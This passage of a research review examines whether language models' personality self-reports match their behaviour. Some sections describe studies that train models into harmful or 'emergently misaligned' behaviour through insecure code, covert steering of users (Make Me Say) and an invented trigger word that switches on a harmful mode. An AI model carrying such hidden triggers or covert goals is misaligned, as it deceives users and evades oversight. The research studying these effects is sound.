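Contreras addressed the objection that human traits may be the wrong ones to ask a model about. The study used 300 new items about things assistants do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Of these, 240 were plain statements and 60 described a scenario with four possible responses. Analysis of the 25 models' answers to the statements produced five traits, which are measured by 100 of the statements.

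The behaviour measure used 2,500 replies, five from each model to each of 20 ordinary user requests. The requests gave the models a chance to show the relevant behaviour but did not require it. Three language models rated all the replies, and 151 people rated 300 of them.

| Trait | What high scorers claim | Alpha | Self-reports and human ratings | Human ratings and AI ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
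| Responsiveness | adapting to the user, engaging | 0.972 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | staying in scope, withholding judgment | 0.974 | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | caution, refusing ambiguous requests | 0.936 | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | originality, confidence, opinions | 0.930 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | disclaimers, preambles, extra offers | 0.940 | 0.40 | 0.53 |

The last two columns show correlations across the 25 models. The self-reports were highly consistent, and human and AI raters largely agreed about how the models behaved. But the self-reports correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09 on average. For instance, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

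The items were new, so the models could not have learned the answers or the scoring key from published copies. But it was still obvious what each item was about, as with a statement about adding disclaimers. The models' answers were as consistent as a good human scale requires, with an alpha of at least 0.93 for every trait, yet for most traits the answers revealed almost nothing about how the models behaved. New wording evidently isn't enough to make an inventory measure behaviour.

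Noise in the human ratings pulls correlations towards zero, which may partly explain the result for verbosity but doesn't seem to explain the one for guardedness. The highest correlation the ratings allow is roughly the square root of their reliability, and reliability would be 1 if a second set of ratings put the models in exactly the same order with the same gaps. For verbosity, reliability was only 0.31, so the limit was about 0.56, and the observed correlation of 0.40 was 71% of it. For guardedness, reliability was 0.62 and the limit was nearly 0.8, but the correlation was slightly negative.

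After Contreras corrected for unreliability, the five correlations averaged 0.15. If the models were describing themselves, their errors would have to be between six and seven times as large as the real differences between them, by the formula above. The errors would also have to be very stable, because the scores hardly changed when the models answered again. Such large and stable errors are possible, but they would be strange in a self-description.

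The small number of models is a more serious limitation. With 25 models, a single correlation can easily be off by 0.4 in either direction, and Contreras estimates that confirming the verbosity result would take about 50. Averaging over the five traits narrows the range to between −0.07 and 0.18, which rules out a strong overall match on these 20 requests. Other requests might reveal the traits better. The models may also adopt a survey-taking persona when they see a rating scale and drop it in conversation. As evidence for this, ranking the models by their answers to the plain statements and to the scenarios gave unrelated orders (a correlation of −0.07), even though both covered the same tendencies.

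Self-reported verbosity, the closest of these traits to talkativeness, correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words in a model's replies and at 0.35 with unrequested offers of further help. A high verbosity self-rating may therefore be a somewhat accurate description of how much a model adds extras, rather than how much it writes. Alternatively, models may simply have read which assistants have a reputation for adding extras.

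On responsiveness, the self-reports agreed better with the AI raters (0.53) than with the human raters (0.18), but the difference was barely significant in a single test. If the difference is real, one explanation is that the models share an idea of a good assistant and use it both to describe themselves and to rate others.

Stories about machines may also influence how models rate themselves. In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) had 22 models rate themselves on 464 pairs of opposite traits, telling them to rate their typical behaviour, not an ideal. They compared the profiles with the public's ratings of 2,000 fictional characters. Among the closest matches for the closed-source models were Data, the android in *Star Trek*, and Janet, the artificial helper in *The Good Place*. A model could get such a profile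 by playing an AI character, but a logical and helpful model would also get it by answering accurately. Prama and colleagues contrast the models' claims to be precise and kind with known problems such as invented facts and flattery. The comparison is loose because a model can be precise in most replies and still invent facts in others.

### Who predicts a model best?

Even an accurate answer might reflect what is true of chatbots in general. Blandfort and Pawar used more than one comparison to detect this, including asking about "AI agents in general". Each of their evaluations covers a range of situations. For sycophancy, these are exam subjects, and the model predicted how often it would give in to a user in each one. The score was the correlation between predicted and measured rates. The researchers chose the prompts using one set of situations and scored the predictions on another.

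| Who or what made the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same model, asked about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model, shown its own measured rates elsewhere | 0.19 |
| A different model, shown the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same model, shown them and asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
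| Other models, shown them and asked about themselves | 0.35 |
| The other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

Models predicted behaviour better when they had more information, but they had no advantage in predicting their own. Given another model's record, Claude Sonnet 4 predicted that model's behaviour better than the model itself did from the same record. Blandfort and Pawar compared each model's answers about the exact questions with the behaviour of all the models. The answers fitted the model's own behaviour at 0.27 and other models' behaviour at 0.25. Frontier models from mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were not detectably better than smaller models at describing themselves.

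This would mean little if all the models behaved alike, since there would be nothing individual to know. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of each model's behaviour was its own:

individual share = 1 − (r ÷ c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the others, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If r were 0.6 and c were 0.9, the individual share would be 0.56. The individual share was about 0.04 for accuracy on exam questions, because the models found the same subjects hard. It was about 0.97 for an evaluation in which the model works for an airline and a customer presses it to break the rules. That left much individual behaviour to predict, but the models' predictions correlated with their behaviour at only 0.01 from a description and 0.11 from the opening of the test. However, each of those correlations rests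 on just seven situations, and forecasting a long exchange from its opening is hard for anyone.

The models' predictions may also have captured something specific to each model. When the models could see the exact questions, their predictions added a little information beyond what the other models' behaviour provided, with an average extra correlation of 0.12. The gain was mainly for bias in decisions about people and for sycophancy. It could come from self-knowledge, or from ways of reading the questions that the other models did not share.

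The clearest effect of asking about "you" was that models rated themselves more favourably than AI agents in general. They put their own rate 15 percentage points lower on average where a high rate meant bad behaviour, and higher on exam questions, where a high rate was good. In an evaluation that tempts models to misuse forbidden tools, every model said it would never do so, whatever the situation. Blandfort and Pawar scored these constant answers as a correlation of zero, which partly explains the low average in the first row of the table.

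If the models could predict their own behaviour but were concealing sensitive answers, indirect questions should have produced better predictions. In one test, the models saw a list of behaviours and reported only how many they would engage in, so they never had to admit to a particular one. The researchers estimated the rate of the sensitive behaviour by comparing answers for lists with and without it. These estimates had an average correlation of 0.00 with actual behaviour. Other indirect questions occasionally predicted behaviour for a single model but not for the group.

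Even so, these failures don't establish that the models had no information about themselves. Blandfort and Pawar note that a made-up answer, a sincere belief picked up second-hand and a consistent misreport can all look the same from outside. Some models consistently rated themselves strongest on the subjects where they gave in most. When the researchers used other data to decide which models' ratings to reverse, the correlation for one type of question about sycophancy rose from 0.23 to 0.35. Ratings that run opposite to behavior can still depend on it, so these models may have been describing themselves, but wrongly. A wrong theory about which subjects make assistants give in could also produce such ratings.

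The predictions also require more detailed self-knowledge than questionnaire answers do. An item like "is talkative" is about a general level of behaviour, while the correlations in the table measure how well a model predicts in which situations its behaviour will be more or less frequent. Someone may know that he talks a lot without knowing at which parties he talks most. Low correlations are therefore stronger evidence against detailed self-knowledge than against a rough sense of one's own level. The models may also have recognised some of the public evaluations and behaved unusually well in them.

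### Predicting one reply is a different skill

Training can make a model better at predicting itself, but what it learns may be narrow. Following Binder and colleagues' work on introspection, Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on 30,000 examples. Each example paired a prompt with a question about the reply the model would give, such as what its second word would be. The correct answers came from the model's own replies. They then tested the models on new kinds of prompt and asked them again about their general tendencies.

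| Model | Correct about its own reply, before and after | Correlation for general tendencies, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

Always giving the most common answer would have been right about 38% to 43% of the time, so the trained models had learned to predict their replies. Their reports of general tendencies hardly changed, except for a small rise in Qwen3.

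Blandfort and Pawar's tentative explanation is that a model's internal activity while reading a prompt already contains much of what will shape its reply, so training only has to connect that information to the answer. No single pass through the network represents how often the model gives in across a thousand conversations, so training may have nothing to connect to an answer about that. They did not test this explanation by looking inside the models. If they are right, evidence that a model can report its momentary states or predict its next reply tells us little about whether its answer to "is talkative" matches its behavior.

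*Position* (2026) urges developers to optimise models for self-consistency by training them until the traits they declare match how they act. This training could work by changing the behaviour to fit the description, so a match would not show that the description came from the behaviour.

### When self-reports do predict behaviour

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), some of whom worked on *The Personality Illusion*, argue in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that the original test was too hard. They note that even in people, Big Five traits rarely correlate with a specific behaviour above 0.20, whereas answers about what someone intends to do in a particular situation correlate at about 0.47. The weak Big Five results in models should therefore be compared with the modest correlations for the same traits in people.

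Eleven models answered questions of this more specific kind, such as how carefully they intended to turn over cards in the card game, and then did the tasks in the same conversation. Their answers correlated with their behaviour at 0.67 for honesty, 0.47 for sycophancy and 0.22 for the card game, with an overall average of 0.40. Under the same conditions, the best Big Five traits correlated with behaviour at only 0.06 to 0.07. The average correlation over all four tasks varied widely between models, from 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

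In a shared conversation, however, the model's answers about itself remain in its context and can influence how it then acts. Kocielnik and colleagues also asked the questions in opposite versions, for example one about playing cautiously and one about playing for gain, and found that models tended to adopt whichever policy they had been asked about. To some extent, then, the questionnaire caused the behaviour it predicted.

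When the questions and the tasks were in separate conversations, the link between answers and behaviour disappeared for sycophancy but remained for honesty and stereotyping. The models' stereotyping was almost perfectly repeatable across conversations and their honesty partly so, but their sycophancy was not repeatable at all. This accounts well for part of the earlier evidence, because if a model's sycophancy in a task depends on the immediate prompt, the model has no lasting tendency for a self-report to describe. It doesn't explain Contreras's result for guardedness, where people's ratings showed fairly stable differences between models.

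On stereotyping, the more strongly a model said it intended to avoid bias in the shared conversations, the more biased its choices were (−0.59). The researchers had expected this, since people who try hard to suppress a bias can show the same pattern. Someone could still predict a model's behaviour by reading such answers in reverse, but the answers would be wrong as descriptions of that behaviour.

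Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that when a model's answers in one conversation are still linked to its behaviour in another, some stable feature of the model shapes both. The answers could be self-descriptions if that feature is the tendency the items ask about. But training could also teach a model to express doubt and, separately, to say that it expresses doubt. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to change the behaviour alone, as in the example of the curt replies.

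## Can a model report a trait it learned only from examples of behaviour?

Researchers can train a model on many examples of a tendency without naming or describing it in the training text, then ask the model about that tendency in a new conversation. If the model's answer differs from the one it gave before training, neither the meaning of the question, which is unchanged, nor the model's old persona can explain the difference.

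### Teaching a taste for risk

In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned some models on examples of risk-seeking choices and others on risk-averse ones. Neither the training examples nor the later questions stated which tendency a model had, yet the models could describe their new tendencies with significant accuracy. Training in both directions is a useful control, because a question that encouraged the answer "risk" would affect both groups alike.

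They also trained models to write insecure code and to play a game called Make Me Say, in which the model steers a person into saying a secret word without saying it first. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated all three experiments with open models. In the risk experiment, a training example might offer a choice between a small guaranteed reward and a 50% chance of a large one, with the gamble as the correct answer.

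| What the model learned to do | One of the questions | Answers that matched the training |
|---|---|---|
| Choose gambles | Which do you prefer, risk or safety? | 100% |
| Write insecure code | Do you write secure or insecure code? | 85% |
| Make someone say "ring" | Which of these ten words do you want the user to say? | 66% |
| Make someone say "spring" | What is the definition of the word you want the user to say? | 56% |

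Bozoukov and colleagues got these results by training only a very small add-on to one layer of the network, leaving the original network unchanged. A much larger add-on to every layer did no better on risk or code, but did somewhat better on the secret words (72% and 68%).

The percentages are hard to interpret because the published tables don't include results for the same models before training. An ordinary model might sometimes understate the quality of its code and call it insecure. One of the risk questions also includes the statement that the model has been fine-tuned to behave in a particular way when choosing between lotteries. A model could guess "risky" from that alone, because training an assistant to be cautious would seem unnecessary. The contrast between risk-seeking and risk-averse models in the original study is therefore better evidence than the 100% figure.

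### Has the whole persona changed?

A defender of the trait-semantics account can reasonably reply that training a model on examples of taking every gamble may turn its persona into a gambler, since that is a familiar kind of character. On this view, the model then answers from the meaning of the question and its new persona, just as it used to answer from the old one.

The earlier mixture formula shows why this is hard to rule out. If w is the weight of behaviour, training changes the answer to an item by

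change in answer = 2 × loading × [w × change in behaviour + (1 − w) × change in persona]

In the earlier example, training on curt replies lowered the answer to "is talkative" from 3.9 to 2.1 if only behaviour counted (w = 1). The answer would fall just as far if only the persona counted (w = 0) and training changed the persona as much as the behaviour. The experiment was supposed to hold the persona constant, but leaving trait words out of the training data doesn't guarantee that.

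Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that this kind of fine-tuning often amounts to adding a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that pushes the model's internal activity towards a general concept whatever the prompt. This is a plausible explanation for the models' self-reports. If the concept is risk, the model will choose gambles and also answer "risk" when asked what it prefers, and that answer needn't draw on any record of its choices. Bozoukov and colleagues showed that a single vector could also reproduce the self-reports about insecure code and secret words, and they suggest that models may be adopting "self-aware personas" for particular contexts.

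But if one vector produces both the gambles and the word "risk", the answer still counts as self-description by the criterion used from the start, which is that one stored character produces both the behaviour and the answer. A defender of the trait-semantics account would have to argue that the behaviour and the answer can vary independently. For example, training might give the model a label such as "gambler", which it uses to answer questions, and separately a habit of gambling. Changing the habit would then leave the answer unchanged.

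A simple check would be to ask the model about other people's preferences too. If a vector merely makes the idea of risk more prominent, the model's answers should also start to describe other people as preferring risk. A change only in its answers about itself would be better evidence that the model had learned something about itself.

### Made harmful and then repaired

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. Such narrow training can make a model harmful on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Vaugrante and colleagues then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code to reverse the misalignment.

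After each stage, they scored the models' replies to 320 provocative prompts and asked the models to rate themselves on scales such as one from harmless to harmful. Both measures run from 0 to 1, and the table shows averages across the three model sizes.

| | Original | After bad examples | After good examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia models, harmfulness of replies | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Trivia models, self-rating | near 0 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
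| Code models, harmfulness of replies | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Code models, self-rating | near 0 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

Across all 15 versions of the models, the rank correlation between self-rating and harmfulness was 0.79. The self-ratings evidently depend on something that the training changed. It could well be the persona, since the villain is a very familiar character, and Vaugrante and colleagues mention earlier work that attributes emergent misalignment to an "evil persona".

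The repair stage is more informative. In the trivia models, it reversed most of the rise in self-rated harm but less than half of the rise in harmful replies. This is roughly what we'd expect if a model could return to describing itself as a good character before it returned to behaving like one. But the gap came from the two smaller models. The full-size model's harmfulness fell from 0.80 to 0.18, and the code models showed no such gap. A difference between the measures could also produce a gap, because Vaugrante and colleagues counted only the worst of ten replies to each prompt, so a model that had mostly recovered could still score badly.

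Vaugrante and colleagues also gave the models the 36-item Moral Foundations Questionnaire-2. They scored each model from −0.5 (furthest towards the original model's moral leanings) to 0.5 (furthest towards the opposite). Training on wrong trivia answers raised the score from −0.17 to 0.09, and the repair lowered it to −0.30. So examples that contain nothing about morality can change answers to a moral inventory. But training on insecure code lowered the score from −0.17 to −0.29, as if these models held their original moral views more strongly. Vaugrante and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous items. The inventory was a less reliable sign of how training had changed the models than asking them whether they were harmful.

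### Preferences that fit no character

A model can use a label such as "gambler" or "villain" to infer only the traits people associate with it. The persona-shift reply would therefore be weaker if a model accurately reported a tendency that belongs to no familiar character.

Make Me Say comes close, since no type of person is known for wanting others to say "ring". But a model trained to steer conversations towards jewellery and weddings may pick "ring" from a list because the training made words related to those subjects more likely, even if the model doesn't represent getting others to say the word as a goal.

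Bozoukov and colleagues also tested whether the vector for one tendency would produce reports of another. The risk vector made a model describe its code as insecure in only 18% to 22% of answers, and the insecure-code vector produced risk-seeking answers in only 10% or 11%. If training had created a generally reckless character, each vector should have strongly affected both kinds of answer. These results rule out a very broad persona, but not a narrower one for each task.

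Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, provide the best test. They had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini make choices on behalf of 100 characters, each with its own kind of purchase. Macbeth, for instance, chose between flats and Thor between refrigerators. The options always differed on the same five attributes, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each. A character chose the option with the higher total of

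weight₁ × attribute₁ + … + weight₅ × attribute₅

Suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 80, floor area −50 and the other three attributes 0, and each attribute runs from 0 to 1. A flat with 0.9 for ceiling height and 0.8 for floor area scores 72 − 40 = 32. One with 0.6 and 0.1 scores 48 − 5 = 43, so Macbeth chooses the smaller flat with the lower ceilings, which reading Shakespeare would not help anyone predict.

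The researchers showed each model 50 choices per character but never the attribute weights behind them. They then used the model's new choices to estimate the weights it had learned, and asked it in separate conversations how heavily it was weighing each attribute.

| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the model's choices and the assigned weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights the model reported and the weights in its choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
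| Weights reported by the untrained model and the weights in the trained model's choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |

The last row shows that common sense and the characters' reputations were almost useless, so the accuracy in the second row has to come from the training examples and not from a familiar character type. The reports were still far from perfect, since a correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70% of the variation in the weights unexplained.

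The defender could say that training created 100 new personas, each with detailed tastes, and that the model used those to answer. The questions were about Macbeth and not about the model, but these personas' tastes contain little except what the examples of behaviour put there, so an answer based on them still depends on learned behaviour. That leaves little disagreement with the self-description account.

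The model may still have learned to choose and to report as two separate skills. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning may have instilled accurate reporting as a side effect, without introspection. Later experiments by Atkinson and colleagues make this more plausible, because choices followed the assigned preferences long before statements did. One could test it by retraining the model to make Macbeth's choices with new preference weights, then checking whether its reports follow the new weights or stay with the old ones.

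The models reported their weights more accurately after Plunkett and colleagues trained them to state the correct weights for half of the characters. The correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also improved the models' reports about the choices they made on behalf of 100 new characters whose preferences they had not been trained on (from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o, and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model). This is more transfer than Blandfort and Pawar found when they trained models to predict single replies, perhaps because Plunkett and colleagues trained and tested the same kind of report.

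Models are only moderately good at explaining untrained preferences without such practice. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), the attribute a model named as driving its choice matched the one inferred from its choices 61% of the time. Common sense can also explain part of that agreement when the preferences are ordinary.

### When behaviour changes and the description does not

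Models do much worse when the questions are less direct. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models behaviours ranging from giving advice as a safety-minded medical expert to mentioning tidal pools in any context. They asked general questions, such as whether the model had unusual characteristics that it showed only for certain prompts. In Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 14 billion parameters, fewer than 10% of answers described the behaviour, and the larger models did no better.

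The researchers then used many models with known behaviours to train an add-on that makes models state what they have learned. With the add-on, models described behaviours absent from its training data in 37.7% of answers at the smallest size and 77.3% at the largest. The information must therefore have been in the models, though they hardly used it when answering without the add-on. However, the add-on is a new part of the system, trained to extract information, so its success doesn't show that the original model describes itself.

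The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference from Betley and colleagues' results. Recognising a tendency when a question mentions risk is easier than coming up with "I mention tidal pools" unprompted. Inventory items resemble the easier kind of question because they name the tendency, as in "is talkative".

Shenoy and colleagues also found that models with the add-on reported a behaviour less often when it had been in the underlying model throughout. For two test behaviours, the rates were 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the researchers had introduced the behaviour after training the add-on. A personality inventory mostly asks about traits that a model has had all along, so experiments with newly trained traits may make self-description look easier than it is.

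Training can also change a model's behaviour while making the model report that behaviour less often. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar. One version learned from 900 recipes that used substitutes for these ingredients. Another was rewarded for recipes that left them out. Neither version was told that there was a rule. The table gives the results for 100 new dishes.

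| | Before training | Trained on recipes | Trained by reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishes for which the model chose none of the five | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Forbidden ingredients it named as ones it would avoid, out of five | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Dishes for which it said a chef would use at least one of the five | 93% | 36% | 14% |

The last row shows that the trained models also stopped mentioning the ingredients when describing what a professional chef would use. They seem to have learned not to write "garlic" at all, which would make it hard for them to list garlic among the things they avoid. The result therefore may not be a clean case of behaviour changing without self-description. Adding 20 examples of the correct self-description to the recipes made no difference to the reporting score.

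Agarwal argues that the model could still access the information, because its answers about which ingredients it would personally use predicted its recipes with 87.8% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for guessing from how often the recipes left out each ingredient. But listing the ingredients it would use is almost the same task as the compliance test in the first row, and a model that never writes "garlic" would do well on both. Also, the recipes in this analysis omitted garlic only 19% of the time, which is impossible for a model that leaves out all five ingredients in about 90% of dishes. The 87.8% therefore seems to come from a different set of recipes or a different version of the model.

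The persona-shift reply fits this experiment fairly well. No familiar character refuses this mixture of ingredients, so training may have created a habit without a matching persona, leaving the model no label to answer from. But the result comes from one small model and one form of question, and is weaker than Plunkett and colleagues' evidence that models can report arbitrary tendencies.

### An invented word and dark traits

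None of these experiments used a standard personality inventory. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) used a multiple-choice test called TRAIT, which is based on the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad. Putting an invented word in a model's prompt changed the model's scores.

They wanted to confine bad behaviour to a special context. They added a new word to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model, then trained the model on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of documents. The documents described AI systems that behave harmfully in a mode named by the new word and normally outside it. After ordinary chat training, they fine-tuned the model on risky medical, financial and sporting advice, using a system prompt that always included a statement that the model was in this mode.

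The model scored low on manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy when the prompt didn't contain the word, and near the top of the scale on all three when it did. With the word, agreeableness and conscientiousness fell, extraversion and neuroticism rose, and openness changed little.

So scores can change a lot even when the prompt contains no ordinary trait word. This rules out the simple word-matching that may have helped models in the persona experiments. But the model could still have answered from meaning, because the documents had explained the invented word in plain English, with terms such as "misaligned" and "harmful". It could treat the word as the name of a character it had read about. The Pangolin model learned to answer in German in much the same way.

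The word's effect on behaviour may instead have come from the examples of bad advice. O'Brien and colleagues trained comparison models on documents that gave the mode a harmless meaning, such as that the AI relates every question to baking. After the same fine-tuning on risky advice, these models misbehaved about as much as the others when the word was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning probably did more than the documents to tie the behaviour to the word.

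However, they gave the personality test only to the model whose documents described harmful AI systems. If the baking model's dark-trait scores also rose, documents calling the mode harmful could not be the cause. A defender of the persona-shift reply could still say that the bad advice had turned the model into a familiar villain. To answer that objection, researchers would have to tie the word to an arbitrary set of preferences like Macbeth's and write test items about those preferences.

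## What would new or disguised items distinguish?

The invented word in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment got its meaning during training. It is easier to leave the model unchanged and change the questionnaire. Researchers can reword an item, write a new one, describe a behaviour without naming the trait, coin a word for the trait, or put the whole item into a cipher. These changes remove the familiar sentence or the word that gives away the trait. But a model that can still answer the item sensibly can still use the item's meaning, so getting the same answer after such a change usually doesn't show that the answer comes from the model's own behaviour.

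### Rewording an item or writing a new one

A model that had stored the published item "is talkative" along with a typical rating might fail to connect the paraphrase "talks a lot" with that rating. But the paraphrase has the same meaning and still looks like part of a personality test. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* tested a 100-item Big Five inventory that had been reworded by hand. Answers still shifted in a flattering direction in longer prompts, by about as much as with the original wording. Given only five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognised a personality survey more than 90% of the time. However, when negations were used to make every item reverse-keyed, GPT-4's average shift fell from 0.81 points to 0.38, so a fair paraphrase has to keep the keying of the original.

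A reworded item also has to keep the original meaning, which is hard. A prompt in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024), the paper that introduced the TRAIT test, asks a model to rewrite sentences in totally different words with the same meaning. It gives the example of changing "I'm talkative" to "Conversation never bore me". But many quiet people are never bored by conversation, so a model that rated the two sentences differently might just be responding to their different meanings.

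Exam questions have right and wrong answers, so they give some idea of how much wording can matter. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 100 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models. Six models averaged 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on paraphrases and 54.5% on versions that described key subjects indirectly without naming them. Reddy M and Karmakar attribute the drop to reliance on familiar wording, but flawed rewrites could also cause one. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because for the indirect versions it averages 7.0 points in their breakdown by model and 11.5 in their breakdown by subject, and the two should nearly agree. GPT-4o scored 8.9 points higher on the paraphrases it wrote than on the originals.

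A novel item, such as "I add details that nobody asked for", goes further because it has no published version for the model to remember, which removes the contamination that Han and colleagues studied. Researchers still need to check that the item is new in substance. *InterviewSim* (2026), a study in which models imitate public figures, offers two checks. It separates interviews from before and after the model's training cutoff, but warns that later interviews may repeat earlier facts. It also measures how closely each test question resembles the nearest question the model has been given. An item writer could compare each new item with every published one in the same way, and treat a very close match as a paraphrase.

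But a new item is as easy to understand as an old one. The Jerusalem Post reports that researchers had ChatGPT predict how groups of people would answer questionnaires that were not on the internet, and one of them said they were very surprised by how well it did. The model could hardly have memorized those answers, so it presumably used the meaning of the questions and what it had learned about people. It could answer new questions about an assistant in the same way, as the 25 models may have done with the items that Contreras wrote.

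### Describing the behaviour without naming the trait

Cue-reduced items, which researchers reword to make the trait harder to spot, are meant to interfere with recognition as well as memory. Song and colleagues rewrote all 84 items of the BFI-44 and PVQ-40 while trying to keep each item's construct, response format and scoring direction. For example, "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say".

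On the BFI-44, the average F1 for recognising the right trait fell from 0.85 to 0.68 across eight models. The models' answers also grouped less by trait. Song and colleagues measured this grouping with eta-squared, the share of the variation between item scores that the trait labels explain. Eta-squared fell from 0.49 to 0.24, against about 0.09 for random labels, and the grouping weakened in all eight models. On the PVQ-40, eta-squared fell only from 0.53 to 0.43, against 0.23 for random labels, and chance could explain the difference (p = 0.078).

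So recognisable wording contributes to the consistency of the BFI-44 answers. The models may still have used item meaning, since an F1 of 0.68 leaves many of the traits recognisable. A model can also choose a rating without the word "extraversion", based on whether a helpful assistant would keep a conversation going.

The loss of consistency isn't strong evidence against self-description either. Outlasting everyone else in a conversation is a much narrower behaviour than being talkative, and a talkative person might rarely do it. Answers about several narrow behaviours could therefore be less consistent with one another even if every respondent described itself accurately.

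Researchers can also remove the verbal items. *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests* (2026) gives models pictures and has them tell stories about what they see, so there is no trait word to recognise. But someone has to decide what a story reveals about the model, and a story about a shy character may only show that the model can write fiction well.

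### Inventing a word for the trait

A prompt could define a new word and then use it in an item: "A velmic person says much more than a question requires. I am velmic." The model can't have learned a typical answer to this item, which contains none of the usual adjectives for an extravert. The definition still gives the model all the meaning it needs.

The word should be new, because a familiar word's old meaning can persist after the word is redefined. *KoAGE* (2026), a study of recently coined Korean words, suggests that a model can keep its existing analysis of how a familiar word was formed even when the prompt supplies the correct definition. A model told that "quiet" now means talkative might similarly keep using the old meaning. *DERELAB* (2026), a test of reasoning, describes generating new words with software that learned which letters tend to follow one another at the start, middle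 and end of words. The resulting words look plausible but have no established meaning.

Current models can probably follow such definitions. In *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V4-Flash each correctly classified all 20 invented verbs of transfer and all 20 invented verbs of motion that they read in context. A score of 20 out of 20 is still compatible with a true success rate as low as 83%, and classifying verbs is easier than applying a new adjective to oneself.

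The nearest precedent in personality research is a study of people, *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* (Arias et al., 2020). The researchers gave 610 participants eight statements about whether intelligence can change, with "gavagai" in place of "intelligence". Nobody told the participants what "gavagai" meant, but Cronbach's alpha for their answers was 0.92. Afterwards, the researchers asked them whether they had given the word a meaning.

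| What participants took "gavagai" to mean | Number of people | Alpha | Correlation with the real intelligence items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 77 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Personality | 109 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Something else | 310 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| Nothing | 114 | 0.55 | 0.21 |

Most people had supplied their own meaning and answered from that. In a second study, 548 people rated how well seven fake adjectives, such as "cethonit" and "wirington", described them. Alpha was 0.89, close to the 0.91 for seven real extraversion adjectives. This time, three response styles best explained the answers. People chose the midpoint, disagreed with everything or answered more or less at random.

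Researchers who use invented words with models should therefore leave some undefined. If a model also agrees that it is "wirington", an undefined word, its agreement with "velmic" may reflect a habit of agreeing. Researchers could also define "velmic" as talkative in half the conversations and as quiet in the other half. A model that uses the definition should reverse its rating, while one that reacts to the sound of the word should give the same rating in both. However, a reversal would fit both the trait-semantics and the self-description accounts.

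### Ciphers and translations

The cipher ROT13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so "is talkative" becomes "vf gnyxngvir". This hides the published wording only from a model that can't decode it. A model that can decode it recovers the original sentence and any rating it has stored for that sentence, so researchers would have to encipher a new item to remove recall.

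Some models may not answer disguised items. Invent with Python (2026), a programming blog, describes sending chatbots a ROT13 message asking them to use a certain name. OpenAI's Instant 5.2 decoded the message and replied, "Yes, Christopher." Claude refused, and the linked guidance on its safety filters warned against cipher-like content. The trial was informal, but it shows that an experiment with disguised items could lose many answers for reasons unrelated to personality.

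Searches have found no study that gave language models personality items written in cipher, or items that use made-up trait words defined in the prompt, so both designs are still proposals.

Translation is a milder disguise, and several studies have used it. *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023) gives the test instructions in ten languages. *AIPsychoBench* (2025) compares scores in other languages with scores in English. On one inventory, extraversion scores averaged 8.2% higher in Russian than in English. The largest difference was 20.2%, in Arabic, on a subscale about basing one's self-worth on God's love.

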